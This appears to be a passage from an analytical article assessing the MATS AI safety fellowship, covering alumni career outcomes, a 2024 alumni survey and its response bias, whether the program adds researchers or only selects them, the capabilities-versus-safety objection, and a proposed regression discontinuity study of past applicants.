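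Some early fellows joined AI companies. Johannes Treutlein (summer 2022) started a doctorate at Berkeley and has worked on alignment at Anthropic since 2024. Nina Panickssery (summer 2023) became a research scientist there. Panickssery's MATS project, a method for steering a language model by changing its internal activity, won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, a leading conference on language processing. Joseph Bloom, a later fellow (winter 2023–24), leads a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

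MATS chose most of these examples for its homepage, so they show what its most successful alumni have done rather than what is typical. In 2025 MATS reported that more than 200 alumni worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the AI Security Institute, RAND and similar organizations. That total combines AI companies with government and nonprofits.

### The 2024 survey

The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, which MATS published in 2024, covers the same four cohorts, so it is the closest thing to a survey of SERI's contribution. That year, 72 alumni answered, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or in AI control, which is research on keeping AI systems safe even if they are misaligned. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. The 49% is the firmer figure, because "independently" can mean a well-funded project or a few months between jobs.

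Just over half of the respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. Only 8% said MATS had not helped them in the process. The most common benefits were better research or technical skills (49%) and a credential that employers recognized (38%).

Since starting MATS, 68% of respondents had published alignment research, though the most common type of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong. MATS also reports that 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. This must be 78% of a smaller group, since only 68% had published anything. It also combines "probably" with "possibly", which is a much weaker answer. MATS sped up publication by more than six months for 10% and by one to six months for 14%.

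Among respondents, 82% said peers were a significant part of the program's value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. Nearly two-thirds had met a research collaborator, while 15% had made none of the kinds of connection MATS asked about.

MATS also asked alumni what harm it had done. Many said none, but one had left with weaker programming skills than they would have gained in a job, and another had strained relations with their doctoral supervisor. A third found the experience slightly negative overall, felt out of place in the field and became less involved. Another had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful.

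### What the missing answers could change

The survey's main weakness is response bias, since the alumni who answered may differ from those who did not. The 72 respondents were 46% of eligible alumni, so about 85 of roughly 157 did not answer. Of the respondents, 56 were doing alignment work, either in a job or independently. If *x* of the non-respondents were too, the share of all eligible alumni doing this work is (56 + *x*) / 157.

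The share of alumni doing alignment work was between 36%, if no non-respondents were doing it, and 90%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field have less reason to fill in a survey about it, so the share is probably below the 78% among respondents. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to be doing alignment work, the share would be about 57%.

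An outside count gives a figure similar to MATS's own but has a similar bias. For *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Chris Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships, 218 of them from MATS. Clay found that about 80% of alumni across the nine were still in AI safety, but called the result rough because it relied on quick judgments and AI tools. The profiles cover perhaps a third to a half of all alumni. Clay would also have missed people who removed the fellowship from their profile, as those who leave the field may do.

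MATS could avoid most of this bias by looking up every alumnus. It told a reader of the 2024 survey that it was doing this, because the survey data were incomplete and people's jobs were usually public. The 75% figure may come from that work. If so, it is more reliable than a survey result, but MATS would still need to publish what it counts as a safety job and how it treats people it cannot find.

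An unsigned online analysis describes a newer survey of MATS alumni, from the third quarter of 2025, but it adds little for now. The analysis reads like an internal MATS document, though MATS does not appear to have published it, and its summary contradicts its table. According to the summary, alumni credited connections and credentials more often than skills, but the table ranks skills first. The breakdown by cohort also omits the first three cohorts, so even if the figures were confirmed, they would reveal little about the SERI years.

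### How many were heading there anyway

Even a complete count of alumni careers would not show what difference MATS made. In the 2024 survey, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. Laura Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) treats this as perhaps the survey's most important finding. People willing to do alignment research unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field without MATS, so MATS may be measuring how well it selects people and reporting that as the effect of its training.

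MATS's effect on a person's career can differ from its effect on an organization, as Hobbhahn's case shows. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by a staff member at the funder Coefficient Giving, Hobbhahn describes reading about AI risk in the first week of university in 2015. By 2022 Hobbhahn was doing safety research on a grant, so MATS did not bring Hobbhahn into the field. But Hobbhahn also says Apollo would not exist without MATS, because its agenda took shape and its first members met there. The founder of Timaeus made the weaker claim that something like its research agenda would probably have appeared without MATS, but more than a year later.

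The same post reports a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Only six named SERI MATS among the four biggest influences on their careers, while 82 named a university group. But fewer than 100 people had been through MATS by early 2023, and the survey mostly captured influences from before then. Even Kidd, who runs MATS, ranked the pilot's reading group fifth, behind a university effective altruism group and *The Precipice*.

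Kidd says the program's purpose is to help people enter AI safety sooner rather than to convert them to it, which is a more modest and believable claim. A list of alumni careers is the wrong evidence for this, because it does not show when each person would otherwise have entered the field.

BlueDot Impact came closer to measuring a change when it evaluated the 2022 run of AI Safety Fundamentals, the introductory course from which MATS had recruited its pilot cohort. It recorded that 18 of the 342 participants were working on AI safety at the start. Two years later, it looked up all the participants online, sent out a survey, and found 123 working on AI safety roughly full-time. Of the 105 additional people, 85 had already wanted to work in AI safety when they applied, and 20 had expressed no such interest. BlueDot believes that most of those 20 would not be in the field without the course,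 which would be at most 6% of participants.

This is better evidence than a count of where people ended up, because it has a baseline and includes people who didn't answer the survey. But it has no comparison group, and some of the 20 might have changed their plans anyway, since ChatGPT came out during those two years and interest in AI safety grew a lot. MATS selects people who are further along than BlueDot's students, so the share whose plans it changes is probably smaller still.

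### Do the labs gain more than safety does?

In the 2024 survey, only one respondent in 72 (1.4%) worked on AI capabilities, meaning research that makes AI systems more powerful. This seems to answer the objection from some critics that MATS supplies staff to companies racing to build more powerful AI. MATS first reported 7%, but corrected this because it had included two people from later cohorts and two who answered late. With the late answers, the figure is three in 74, or 4%. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage of training in which a model acquires most of its abilities. The third was helping safety startups at an incubator.

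The correction was reasonable, but the figure does not settle the objection. MATS explained that fellows on safety teams at AI companies had generally described their work as alignment. A critic who thinks safety teams help those companies sell products or look more responsible than they are would want to know how many alumni work at the companies in any role, which the survey does not report.

Kidd replied to this objection in *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* (2023). Most fellows already had or were studying for a graduate degree in a technical subject, and Kidd believed most would have worked in AI anyway. MATS also paid less than an industry internship and advertised mainly among people already worried about AI risk. Kidd estimated that one additional safety researcher was worth five to ten typical capabilities researchers, so losing a few people from each cohort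 to capabilities work would not cancel out the benefit.

Advertising to people who already worry about AI risk keeps out those who only want a job at a lab, but it also makes the program less likely to greatly change what its participants go on to do.

In a more recent exchange, MATS said its career data showed eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job. That means one in nine of the alumni in either kind of job work in capabilities, well above the survey's figure. MATS also said in that exchange that one safety researcher is worth closer to 100 capabilities researchers. That estimate rose tenfold in about three years, so it is better read as an opinion about the field, and the case for MATS shouldn't depend on it.

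A defender of the program argued, using invented numbers, that if a field had 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS added 500 to each, the ratio would improve from 10:1 to 7:1. The argument holds if safety depends on the balance between the two groups. If it depends on how much time is left before someone builds a dangerous system, the extra 500 capabilities researchers do harm however many safety researchers join them. Another participant objected that some alignment work speeds up capabilities by making today's models more useful without solving alignment for much stronger ones.

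### Growth and quality

The other objection in Kidd's 2023 post was that the field was growing faster than it could absorb people or maintain its standards. Kidd answered that alumni were founding teams that hired others, and that fellows had to write a research plan explaining which threat their project addressed. MATS also told them to learn their mentors' views without simply adopting them. These are sensible precautions, though Kidd gave no evidence of how well they worked.

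In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd argued that the field had been too cautious. Kidd cited an influential 2022 memo against mass movement building and noted that the leading AI companies had since doubled or tripled in size each year without seeming to worry about dilution. As MATS grew, its acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to about 4% in summer 2025, which mainly shows that applications grew faster than places. One critic doubted that selection could protect the field, because people who feel shut out have a reason to game the selection standards.

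Buck Shlegeris, CEO of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, told Coefficient Giving that MATS had helped produce a huge amount of research that Shlegeris was glad existed. Shlegeris also thought it unclear whether MATS or Redwood had the better approach to increasing safety research. The praise is somewhat credible because the two organizations have rival philosophies, although Redwood has also hired MATS alumni.

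The more pressing question now may be whether MATS trains the right people. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. Żurek thinks the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* similarly argues that almost all entry programs train researchers, although few people still think research is the most neglected career. If junior researchers are plentiful, an employer who hires a MATS alumnus might otherwise have hired someone just as good, in which case MATS changed who got the job but did not add a researcher to the field.

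### A stronger test

Thomas-Walters looked at 17 AI safety training programs, including MATS, and found that none had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who did not take part. The programs already have nearly all they would need for such a comparison, because they score their applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details.

The proposed test is a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants just above and just below the admission line. Applicants this close to the line are probably about equally able, so if many more of those just above it are working full-time in AI safety 18 months later, the program is the most likely reason. Researchers could run this test on past applicants using public information about their jobs, though they would need consent or another legal basis for using the applicants' scores.

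The method depends on selectors being unable to rank similar applicants precisely, and there is some evidence that they can't. Thomas-Walters cites an exercise that compared a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers with later ratings. The average barely changed, but individual ratings changed a good deal, with a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. One of the two people who did best had initially been rated below average.

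MATS would be a difficult case because mentors choose their own fellows, so there is no single line. For its Empirical track, however, it now uses standardized tests to decide whose applications reach the mentors. Passing gives an applicant only a chance of admission, which the analysis would have to allow for:

effect of MATS = (difference in the share working in AI safety) / (difference in the share admitted)

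Suppose 20% of people just above the line got into MATS and nobody just below it did, and that 55% of those just above later worked in AI safety, compared with 50% of those just below. Dividing the 5-point difference by 20% gives an estimated effect of 25 percentage points on those admitted. This assumes that passing the tests helped people only by getting them into MATS.

A single cohort is also too small to reveal a modest effect, though it could reveal a large one. Even in the simpler case of comparing 60 people just admitted with 60 just rejected, the margin of error on the difference would be about 18 percentage points. Thomas-Walters therefore suggests pooling several programs.

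MATS encourages rejected applicants to reapply and says it routinely admits people after several attempts. Others join a different fellowship. The test would therefore measure the value of getting into MATS at one particular time, compared with the next best option. It would also provide little evidence about the strongest fellows, who are far above the admission cutoff and may account for most of a program's value.

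Kidd has resisted a stricter version, in which MATS would choose at random among good applicants. Kidd argued that mentors are volunteers who want the best fellows available, and that results would take 6 to 18 months when human-level AI may be only a few years away. These are serious objections to a randomized trial, but as Thomas-Walters pointed out, they do not apply to a study of past applicants, because it would not change who gets in.

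Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. Those reviews may be good, but outsiders can't check them, and Coefficient Giving has an interest in defending its past funding decisions. MATS itself seems dissatisfied with what it knows. *Impact Analyst* (2026), a job advertisement MATS posted in September, describes the organization's understanding of its own impact as "more qualitative than it should be." MATS wanted someone who could start by December 1, 2026, and would judge the program by its counterfactual effect instead of raw counts.
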